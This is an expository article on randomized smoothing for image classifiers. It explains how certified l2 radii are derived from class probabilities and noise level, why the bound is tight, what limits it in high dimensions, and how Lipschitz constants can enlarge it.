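# What determines the certified radius of randomized smoothing classifiers

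## Encoders, smoothed classifiers and certified radii

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It takes an existing classifier, most often a neural network that sorts images, runs it on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common class. One can compute a certified radius from the vote shares alone. The majority prediction cannot change within this distance of the input, a guarantee that the original classifier usually lacks.

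*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proved the first guarantee of this kind using differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the output of a computation on a database. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) then proved a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave randomized smoothing its name and proved the radius now in general use, which is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from the class probabilities alone.

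Certified radii vary widely across inputs and models. Some causes, such as the amount of noise, appear in the formula for the radius. Others, such as how a network represents its inputs internally, affect the radius only through the vote shares.

### Adversarial perturbations and l2 distance

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) define an adversarial example as an input x′ within a small distance ε of the original x that receives a different class. They reproduce a well-known case in which faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, although a person sees no difference.

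The definition needs a measure of distance, and the natural one for Gaussian noise is l2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate of the input. For an image, the coordinates are the brightness values of the pixels in each colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of l2 length 1.0 on this scale could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or 1,000 pixels by 8, when the changes are converted to the familiar range of 0 to 255.

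Other measures of distance include the l∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Some changes that preserve the content of an image are large by all of these measures. For example, rotating a photograph slightly alters most of its pixels, so a certificate for small l2 perturbations usually doesn't cover the rotation.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most defences against adversarial perturbations are empirical, meaning that their designers test them against known attacks and report that the attacks fail. The most successful example is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. But a failed attack is weak evidence, since a better attack may succeed later. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) traces one cycle of attacks and defences. Adversarial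 training stopped single-step attacks, attackers turned to multi-step attacks, defensive distillation countered those, and later attacks broke defensive distillation.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size, called the certified radius, changes the prediction. The certified radius is a lower bound on what *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) calls the robust radius, which is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction differs. Computing the robust radius of a deep network is very hard, and exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations when Cohen and colleagues surveyed them. Randomized smoothing computes a lower bound instead, so a small certified radius may mean that an adversarial example is close by, or only that the proof could not rule one out.

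### The base model: an encoder and a head

The base model is the ordinary classifier that runs on the noisy copies. It can be thought of as an encoder followed by a head. The encoder maps an input to a feature vector, a list of numbers (often several hundred or more) that summarises the input. The head maps the feature vector to one score per class, and the base model returns the class with the highest score. A linear head computes each score as a weighted sum of the features. Another common kind of head scores each class by the cosine similarity between the feature vector and a reference vector for that class. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

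The margin is the top class's score minus the second-highest score. If a base model gives "panda" 0.8, "gibbon" 0.5 and every other class less, the margin is 0.3. A perturbation flips the prediction once it moves the features far enough to reduce the margin past zero, so robustness depends on the size of the base model's margin and how far its features move when the input moves.

The second property can be expressed as a worst case or as an average. The worst case is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If an encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 2, shifting the input by 0.1 shifts its features by at most 0.2. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the global constant, the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs, from the local constant, the largest ratio over pairs inside a given region,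 such as a small ball around one image. The local constant never exceeds the global one and may be much smaller.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses an average-case measure called the Gaussian robustness score. The score is the expected cosine similarity, over the noise, between the features of an input and those of a copy with Gaussian noise added, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that noise barely changes the direction of the feature vector on average, but the score doesn't measure the effect of a single carefully chosen perturbation.

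The first certificates did require this kind of knowledge. Lecuyer and colleagues split the network into the computation before the noise and the computation after it, and their guarantee depends on the sensitivity of the first part, which is its Lipschitz constant. When the noise is added directly to the image, no computation precedes it, so the sensitivity is 1. Cohen and colleagues always add the noise to the image, so their certificate can treat the encoder and head together as a black box.

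### The smoothed classifier, step by step

The smoothed classifier is a second classifier that one builds on top of the base model. For an input x it works as follows.

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The same σ applies to every input.
2. Draw a random number for each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently of the others, and add these numbers to x.
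3. Run the noisy copy through the encoder and the head, and write down the class that the base model returns.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, and return the class with the most votes.

If f is the base model and ε the noise, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to predict for x + ε. The probability of that class is the top-class probability, p_A, and the probability of the runner-up class is p_B. Some authors average the base model's scores over the noise instead of counting votes, which makes training easier because averages change smoothly with the network's weights.

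p_A is the limit that the vote share approaches as the number of noise samples grows, and nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Practitioners instead draw a finite number of samples and calculate a lower bound that p_A exceeds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. They use this slightly pessimistic value in place of p_A in the radius formula. We can treat p_A as known until we discuss sampling.

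The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 the noise vector has a typical l2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random perturbation masks the small adversarial one. The noise can do this without destroying the image because it is spread over all the coordinates and rarely lines up with the few directions that matter to the classifier, whereas an attacker concentrates the whole perturbation in those directions.

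### The radius formula

The certified radius of the smoothed classifier at x is

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. Probabilities below one half give negative values, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The formula applies Φ⁻¹ to p_A and p_B, takes half the gap between the results and multiplies it by the noise level. Its proof finds the worst base model that is compatible with the two probabilities.

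Most published certificates use a simpler version. Whatever share of the votes the top class does not win, the runner-up can have at most all of it, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, which makes Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) equal to −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

At σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.90 gives a radius of about 0.64, one of 0.99 gives 1.16, and one of 0.999 gives 1.55. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.52 to the radius and takes nine percentage points. The next 0.38 takes less than one point, although those noisy copies may be the hardest to win. The same calculation for two other noise levels shows how the two quantities combine:

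| Top-class probability p_A | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.5 | Radius at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

Along each row, the radius grows with σ because p_A is held fixed, but in practice raising σ also changes p_A. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that too much noise can erase the signal that the classifier relies on. If an input has p_A = 0.90 at σ = 0.5, doubling the noise level enlarges its radius only if p_A remains above about 0.74. If p_A falls below one half, the simplified formula certifies nothing.

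The simplification reduces the certified radius only slightly when p_A is close to 1, but more when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. If p_A = 0.90 and the runner-up has only 0.02, the full formula gives a radius of 0.83 at σ = 0.5, while the short one gives 0.64. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.15, the short formula certifies no radius, while the full one still certifies 0.23. Delattre and colleagues point out that such cases become more common at high noise levels because the votes scatter. A drawback of the full formula is that it requires bounding several probabilities at once from the same samples.

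Neither version includes any property of the network itself. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that, for Gaussian noise in general, the bounds hold regardless of the architecture and input, given the class probability and perturbation size. Two base models with the same p_A and p_B at the same σ get the same radius, even if one has a far more sensitive encoder. Sensitivity and margin still affect the radius because they help determine how many noisy copies are classified correctly.

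### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

A certified radius applies to a single input, so researchers usually compare models across a test set by their certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy, and it cannot increase as r grows. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 for a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%.

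One model can have higher certified accuracy than another at small radii but lower at large ones, so Zhai and colleagues also reported the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. For example, if a test set has three correctly classified images with radii of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and one misclassified image, certified accuracy is 75% at radius 0, 50% at radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 1.0. The ACR is 0.5, which is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

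The ACR is a poor guide on its own. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier, which returns the same class for every input, can reach an arbitrarily high ACR given enough noise samples. Its p_A is 1 everywhere, so its radius has no limit, and the inputs that belong to that class supply the average. Less extreme models also benefit, because the radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds just over 0.7 to its radius, slightly more than lifting a hard input from no certificate to p_A = 0.76. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set instead. Without the certified accuracies beside it, an ACR does not show whether a model is moderately robust on most inputs or very robust on a few.

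### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier at the noise level used for certification, not to the base model. The base model may classify 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph as "panda" and still switch to "gibbon" when someone slightly alters the clean photograph. An operator who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base model alone to save computing time therefore has no guarantee.

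The guarantee also covers only whether the prediction stays constant, not whether it is correct. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a random classifier that outputs one fixed class with probability 0.75 on every input. At σ = 0.5, each of its predictions receives a certified radius of 0.34, even though most of them may be wrong. On a labelled test set, certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct predictions, but in use the true labels are unknown.

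A smoothed classifier can also certify a wrong answer on an input that an attacker has already altered. If the attacker cannot have moved the input by more than ε, and the certified radius at the received input is larger than ε, then the classifier would have given the same answer on the original input. Whether that answer is right depends on the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

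## What can be proved from the class probabilities alone

The radius formula uses only σ and the class probabilities at one input, yet it covers every perturbation up to a certain length. Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the worst base model among all those with the same class probabilities. If a perturbation doesn't change the prediction with that base model, it doesn't change the prediction with any of the others.

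### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the base model returns A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A > 1/2. The claim is that the smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ for every perturbation δ with l2 length ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x form a round Gaussian cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. The base model divides the input space into a region where it returns A and a region where it returns B. The A region contains a share p_A of the first cloud, and the smoothed classifier returns A at x + δ if the A region contains more than half of the second. The proof assumes nothing else about the A region, so it has to cover the worst case, which is the region that contains a share p_A of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second.

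The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, solves this problem. In its original setting, a statistician has one observation from one of two distributions and wants the test that most often recognises the second, subject to a limit on false alarms when the observation came from the first. The best test computes the likelihood ratio, which is the density of the second distribution at the observation divided by the density of the first, and reports the second distribution when the ratio exceeds a threshold. The worst A region instead consists of the points where the ratio is low, because these points add little to the second cloud's share relative to what they add to the first's.

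Let S be the set of points where the ratio is at most t, with t set so that S contains exactly a share p_A of the first cloud. No other region with the same share of the first cloud has a smaller share of the second. Any such region must include a piece outside S and leave out a piece inside S, and the two pieces have equal probability under the first cloud. Under the second cloud, the piece outside S has more than t times that probability, while the piece inside S has at most t times it. Swapping the two pieces therefore turns the region into S and lowers its share of the second cloud.

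For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the likelihood ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It is therefore constant on any hyperplane perpendicular to δ, and it increases along δ. S is everything on the near side of one such hyperplane, so the worst base model is a linear classifier with that hyperplane as its decision boundary.

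What remains is to solve for the radius. The component of the noise along δ is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the near side contains a share p_A of the first cloud when the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The centre of the second cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the near side contains a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the second cloud, where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. This share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Only the length of δ appears in the condition, so the result holds in every direction.

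For example, at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the worst-case boundary is 1.16 away from x. Class A is guaranteed about 91% of the votes after a perturbation of length 0.5 and about 63% after one of length 1.0. At length 1.16 the guarantee falls to 50%, so class A is no longer certain to have a majority.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the worst base model has two parallel boundaries. Class A occupies the near side of one, the runner-up occupies the far side of the other, and the remaining classes fill the slab between them. At x + δ, class A keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), while any other class has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). These bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the full formula for the certified radius. The proof still works with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

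Replacing p_B by 1 − p_A assigns the probability of all the remaining classes to the runner-up. The full formula can certify an input with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.15, but the short formula cannot, because it sets the runner-up's probability to 0.55, which is higher than p_A.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that many earlier papers state their guarantees with both probabilities but set p_B to 1 − p_A in their code. Cohen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the votes the top class loses usually go to a single runner-up. Their procedure abstains whenever the lower bound on p_A is below one half, which seems reasonable for confident models but leaves inputs like the one above uncertified.

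### Why no larger ball is possible

Cohen and colleagues' second theorem shows that the radius R is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base model with exactly the given class probabilities whose smoothed classifier changes its prediction. The proof uses the worst-case classifier from the first theorem, which is such a model. The l2 ball of radius R is therefore the largest set of perturbations that any analysis can certify from p_A and p_B alone.

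The worst-case model differs for each direction of δ, however, and a real base model cannot match all of them at once. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example with a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. The base model returns class B on a band around zero and class A everywhere else. If the band runs from −0.61 to 0.61, class B gets 46% of the votes at x = 0 and fewer at every other point, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and no perturbation can change its answer. The certified radius at zero is still only 0.1. A tight radius therefore does not imply that an adversarial example lies just beyond it.

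### When the base model is linear

For a two-class linear base model there is always an adversarial example just beyond the radius. Such a model returns one class when w·x + b is positive and the other when it is negative, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. The true distance from x to its decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves this classifier unchanged, because a Gaussian cloud always has more than half of its mass on the side where its centre lies. Its top-class probability is

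p_A = Φ( |w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖) ),

and putting this into σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives back |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the true distance.

For a linear base model, the certified radius does not depend on the noise level σ. If the boundary is 1.0 away, then p_A is 0.977 at σ = 0.5 and 0.841 at σ = 1.0, and the certified radius is 1.0 in both cases. A larger σ multiplies the radius by more, but it lowers p_A by exactly enough to offset this. Any gain from raising σ must therefore come from nonlinearity in the base model.

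### The same result as a Lipschitz bound

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) generalize the guarantee. For any function h of the input with values between 0 and 1, let ĥ(x) be its average over Gaussian noise around x. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most r/σ when the input moves by a distance r. If h equals 1 where the base model returns a certain class and 0 elsewhere, ĥ(x) is the probability of that class.

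A perturbation of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ, so it narrows the gap between them by at most 2r/σ. The prediction therefore cannot change while r is less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the certified radius.

To prove the Lipschitz property, Salman and colleagues bound the slope of ĥ at a point where its value is p. The steepest case is again a half-space, with slope φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is at most 1/σ.

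Because h need not be a vote, the result covers quantities other than class probabilities. Levine and colleagues use it to certify saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* applies it to the Gaussian robustness score of an encoder. The constant 1/σ depends only on the noise level, not on the base model, whereas the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary deep network is unknown. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, that the easily computed estimate, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too pessimistic.

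Bounding the slope of Φ⁻¹(p_A) certifies a larger radius than bounding the slope of the probability itself. The slope of the probability, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ. At that slope, a class probability of 0.99 would fall to 1/2 over a distance of 1.23σ, so this bound certifies a radius of 1.23σ. The bound on Φ⁻¹(p_A) certifies 2.33σ from the same information. Salman and colleagues also prove a bound on the slope of the probability, but its constant is twice as large as necessary, so it would certify only 0.61σ.

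| Top-class probability p_A | Radius from the plain bound | Radius from the bound on Φ⁻¹(p_A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.90 | 1.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 1.25σ | 3.09σ |

The two bounds nearly agree when p_A is close to one half and diverge as it approaches 1. The plain bound assumes that the probability falls at the maximum rate throughout, but a probability of 0.99 can initially fall at no more than about a fifteenth of that rate. As a result, the plain bound can never certify more than 1.25σ, however reliable the base model is. Nearly all of the increase in certified radius at very high values of p_A comes from taking the shape of the bell curve into account.

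### What this leaves for the encoder

At a given σ, the encoder affects the certified radius only through the class probabilities. A linear classifier shows how the encoder's sensitivity can affect those probabilities. Its margin is |w·x + b| and the Lipschitz constant of its score is ‖w‖, so p_A depends on the margin divided by ‖w‖σ. If the boundary is originally one σ away, halving ‖w‖ at a fixed margin raises p_A from 0.84 to 0.977 and doubles the certified radius.

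No such exact relation holds for deep networks. As Cohen and colleagues note, a high-dimensional Gaussian has almost no mass near its centre, so the encoder's behaviour at or near the clean image has almost no direct effect on p_A. An encoder could have a very large local Lipschitz constant at the clean image and still receive a large radius, provided that the base model classifies the noisy copies reliably. Conversely, an encoder that barely reacts to small perturbations may produce useless features at σ = 0.5, and its stability then does not increase the certified radius. To account for that stability directly, a certificate would need more than the class probabilities, such as a bound on the base model's rate of change.

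### Input dimension

The formula does not contain the number of input coordinates, d, even though the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image at σ = 0.5 is nearly 200 times as long as a typical radius of 1. This is possible because the two clouds differ only along δ, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in any number of dimensions. The other 150,527 directions supply nearly all of the length of the noise, but the clouds have the same distribution in those directions. The radius should therefore be compared with 0.5 rather than with the full length of the noise.

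In higher dimensions, a given radius protects against smaller uniform changes, because changing each of d coordinates by a gives a perturbation of l2 length a√d. On the 224 by 224 image, a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against such changes only up to a = 0.0013, or about 0.33/255, which is a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the same radius covers changes of up to 2.3/255 per coordinate.

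Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose we adapt a smoothed classifier for small images to images with twice the width and height by first averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier can use twice the noise level with the same class probabilities, and its certified radius doubles. This argument is sound, but √d also doubles, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. To improve the guarantee per pixel, the base model would have to use the finer detail in the larger image.

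For Gaussian noise, an upper bound by Wu and colleagues on the certified l2 radius stays near 5σ whatever the dimension d. The bound, which applies to any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin, multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that holds a certain share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius grows roughly as σ√d, which cancels the √d in the denominator. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reads the bound as showing that the certified radius diminishes with d, but the l2 radius shrinks only if σ has to fall as d grows, and that depends on the images and the base model.

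### Other norms

The l_p length of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its absolute changes, where p is an exponent, not a probability. When p = 1, the length is the sum of the absolute changes, and as p grows without limit, it approaches the l∞ distance.

Gaussian noise certifies the same radius for l1 as for l2, because the l1 length of a perturbation is never smaller than its l2 length and the two are equal when only one coordinate changes. Yang and colleagues prove that this radius is tight and derive tight l1 radii for a family of noise distributions. They got better l1 results with uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value in a fixed interval. On ImageNet, at an l1 radius of 2.0, their certified accuracy was 42%, against 26% for an earlier method with Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

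*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for p > 2, the Gaussian certificate gives an l_p radius equal to the l2 radius divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the input dimension. For l∞ the divisor is √d, or 388 for the 224 by 224 image. Certifying that image against changes of up to 8/255 in every coordinate therefore requires an l2 radius of 12.2. Even with p_A = 0.999, σ must be about 3.9, nearly four times the brightness range.

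Kumar and colleagues prove that switching to another symmetric continuous noise distribution cannot improve the dependence on d if the noise is drawn independently from that same distribution in each coordinate. Their proof uses a base model that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. If an attacker adds a to every coordinate, the sum moves by a·d, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. A change of order σ/√d per coordinate is therefore enough to flip the prediction.

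Some noise distributions give much smaller radii. Kumar and colleagues show that for uniform noise the l2 radius is always below 2√3σ/√d, even if p_A is 1. For the 224 by 224 image at σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.0045. Uniform noise samples only a cube around x, and in high dimensions a tiny shift along the diagonal moves more than half of the cube's volume outside the original cube, where the votes at x give no information. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so a p_A of 1 would mean that the base model returns the same class almost everywhere. A different noise shape is also unlikely to compensate by raising p_A. In tests on CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, Kumar and colleagues found that at a fixed σ the shape had almost no effect on how often the base model returned the correct class.

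Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent coordinates. They prove that for p > 2, any noise that guarantees a fixed l_p radius for all base models must have a variance that grows at least as fast as d^(1 − 2/p) in 99% of the pixels. For l∞, the variance must grow at least in proportion to d, so on large enough images the noise overwhelms the content. The result leaves open whether some base model could still classify such noisy images well.

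Yang and colleagues show that when the input dimension d is large, no smoothing method that uses only the class probabilities under noise can certify useful accuracy beyond an l_p radius of order min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)), even if the noise distribution varies from input to input. Their result does not rule out a larger radius for a method that also uses facts about the base model.

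## What can be proved when the base model's rate of change is bounded

The worst-case base model is a linear classifier that switches abruptly between classes at its boundary. A limit on how fast the base model's scores can change rules out this classifier, so a proof that uses the limit can certify a larger radius than a proof that uses only the class probabilities.

### The margin radius

A limit on the rate of change certifies a radius even without noise. Suppose that the base model's vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama showed in 2018 that the base model's prediction cannot change within the distance

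R = margin / (√2 L).

The smallest change to the score vector that eliminates the margin lowers the top score by half the margin and raises the runner-up's score by the same amount. This change has length margin/√2, so it requires a perturbation of length at least margin/(√2 L). With a margin of 0.3 and L = 2, the radius is about 0.11. If L instead bounds the rate of change of each class's score separately, the top score can fall at rate L while the runner-up's rises at rate L, and the radius is margin/(2L).

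This certificate requires one run of the network and no sampling, and it applies to the base model itself. The difficulty is that L must be both known and small. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to change its prediction. On the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

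Since L is in the denominator, overestimating it gives a valid but unnecessarily small radius, and underestimating it gives a radius that may be false.

### Combining the constant with noise

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, combine a Lipschitz constant with Gaussian noise. Their theorem covers smoothed classifiers that average the base model's scores instead of counting votes, because a vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

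The scores must be non-negative and add up to a fixed total r, which Delattre and colleagues call the mass. When r = 1, the scores are ordinary class probabilities. To obtain such scores, they subtract the same number from every raw score and replace negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the total is r. This step never increases the Lipschitz constant, and it preserves margins smaller than r.

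If each class's score has Lipschitz constant L, its average over the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L · erf( r / (2√2 Lσ) ).

The error function, erf, gives a probability here: the chance that one component of the noise falls between −r/(2L) and r/(2L).

To prove the bound, Delattre and colleagues take a direction and pair each noise vector with its mirror image across the plane perpendicular to that direction. If the noise has component z along the direction, the two noisy copies of the input are 2|z| apart, so their scores differ by at most 2L|z|. The scores also never differ by more than r. Averaging the smaller of these two limits over the noise, with weight |z|/(2σ²), gives the formula.

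The bound is tight because a simple base model attains it. This model's score rises along one direction from 0 to r with slope L and is flat before and after, which makes a ramp of width r/L. If x lies at the middle of the ramp, the slope of the averaged score there is L times the share of noisy copies that land on the ramp, which equals the bound.

The ramp also explains the two limits. When the noise is small compared with the ramp, nearly all the noisy copies land on it and the bound is close to L, so smoothing barely improves it. When the noise is much wider than the ramp, the bound approaches r/(σ√(2π)), which doesn't depend on L. For r = 1 this is the plain smoothing bound of 0.40/σ, which holds for any base model. The combined bound is always below both limits.

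Combining them improves most on the better of the two limits at σ = r/(L√(2π)), where the limits are equal. The error function is then 0.79, so the combined bound is about 21% below either limit, and the margin radius grows by slightly more than a quarter. At a fixed margin, raising σ further still increases the radius, because the combined bound keeps falling.

When L = 1, r = 1 and σ = 0.4, the base model's constant limits the slope of each averaged score to 1, and smoothing alone limits it to 0.997. Together they limit it to 0.79. If the top class has an averaged score of 0.8 and the only other class has 0.2, the margin is 0.6. Either limit alone then certifies a radius of 0.30, and the combined bound certifies 0.38.

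### The test on CIFAR-10

Delattre and colleagues tested the combined bound on a small network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 5. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with noise at σ = 0.4, set r = 3 and drew 10,000 noise samples per image. They used a version of the theorem for the whole score vector, in which the bound is L·erf(r/(2Lσ)). The best noise level is then r/(L√π), or 0.34 for this network. At that level, the network's design and the smoothing each give a bound of 5 separately, and the combined bound is 3.95.

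| Radius | Certified accuracy, Lipschitz bound alone | Certified accuracy, smoothing alone | Certified accuracy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.0% | 47.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.19 | 33.6% | 32.0% | 46.2% |
| 0.25 | 27.2% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| 0.28 | 24.6% | 27.9% | 35.1% |
| 0.42 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 21.9% |
| 0.50 | 9.2% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

All three columns use the margin radius, not the Φ⁻¹ radius of Cohen and colleagues, so the middle column understates what ordinary randomized smoothing can do. With r = 3, no margin can exceed 3, so smoothing alone cannot certify a radius above 3/(5√2), or 0.42, however confident the network is, which explains the zero at radius 0.50. The combined bound raises this maximum to 0.54.

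Reducing the constant from 5 to 3.95 can account for only part of the gain at radius 0.25. If both smoothed methods used the same averaged scores, the smaller constant would multiply every radius by 1.27. The combined method's accuracy at 0.25 would then equal the accuracy of smoothing alone at about 0.20, which cannot be higher than the 32.0% it reached at 0.19. The reported figure is 39.1%. The smoothed methods also took about 0.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.004 seconds for the Lipschitz bound alone.

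A smaller total r lowers the smoothing limit r/(σ√(2π)) without adding noise, but it also caps the margin at r. Delattre and colleagues found that different values of r gave different certified accuracy curves, and they describe the usual r = 1 as one choice among many.

### The constant inside the Φ⁻¹ radius

The margin radius grows in proportion to the margin, but the Φ⁻¹ radius grows without limit as the top class's probability approaches 1. A later paper by Delattre and colleagues, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, therefore adds the Lipschitz constant to the bound on Φ⁻¹ instead.

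For scores between 0 and 1, the worst-case base model is again a ramp of slope L, this time positioned so that its average over the noise around x equals the observed value p. Suppose that the ramp runs from a to b = a + 1/L, measured from x along the direction of steepest increase. The slope of Φ⁻¹ of the averaged score at x is then at most

L · (Φ(b/σ) − Φ(a/σ)) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the standard normal density. The numerator is L multiplied by the share of noisy copies on the ramp, and the denominator converts the slope of p into the slope of Φ⁻¹(p). A numerical search finds a. As L grows, the ramp becomes a cliff and the expression approaches 1/σ, which is the standard bound.

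The theorem is called local because its bound depends on p, which varies from point to point, and its final constant is the largest value of the bound in a ball around x. The proof still requires L to hold everywhere, including at the noisy copies.

With two classes, the certified radius is the distance from x to the middle of the ramp, where the averaged score is one half. The table compares the certificates at L = 1 and σ = 0.4, assuming in every column that the smoothed classifier averages scores.

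| Averaged score of the top class | Margin radius, L or smoothing alone | Margin radius, combined | Φ⁻¹ radius | Φ⁻¹ radius with L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

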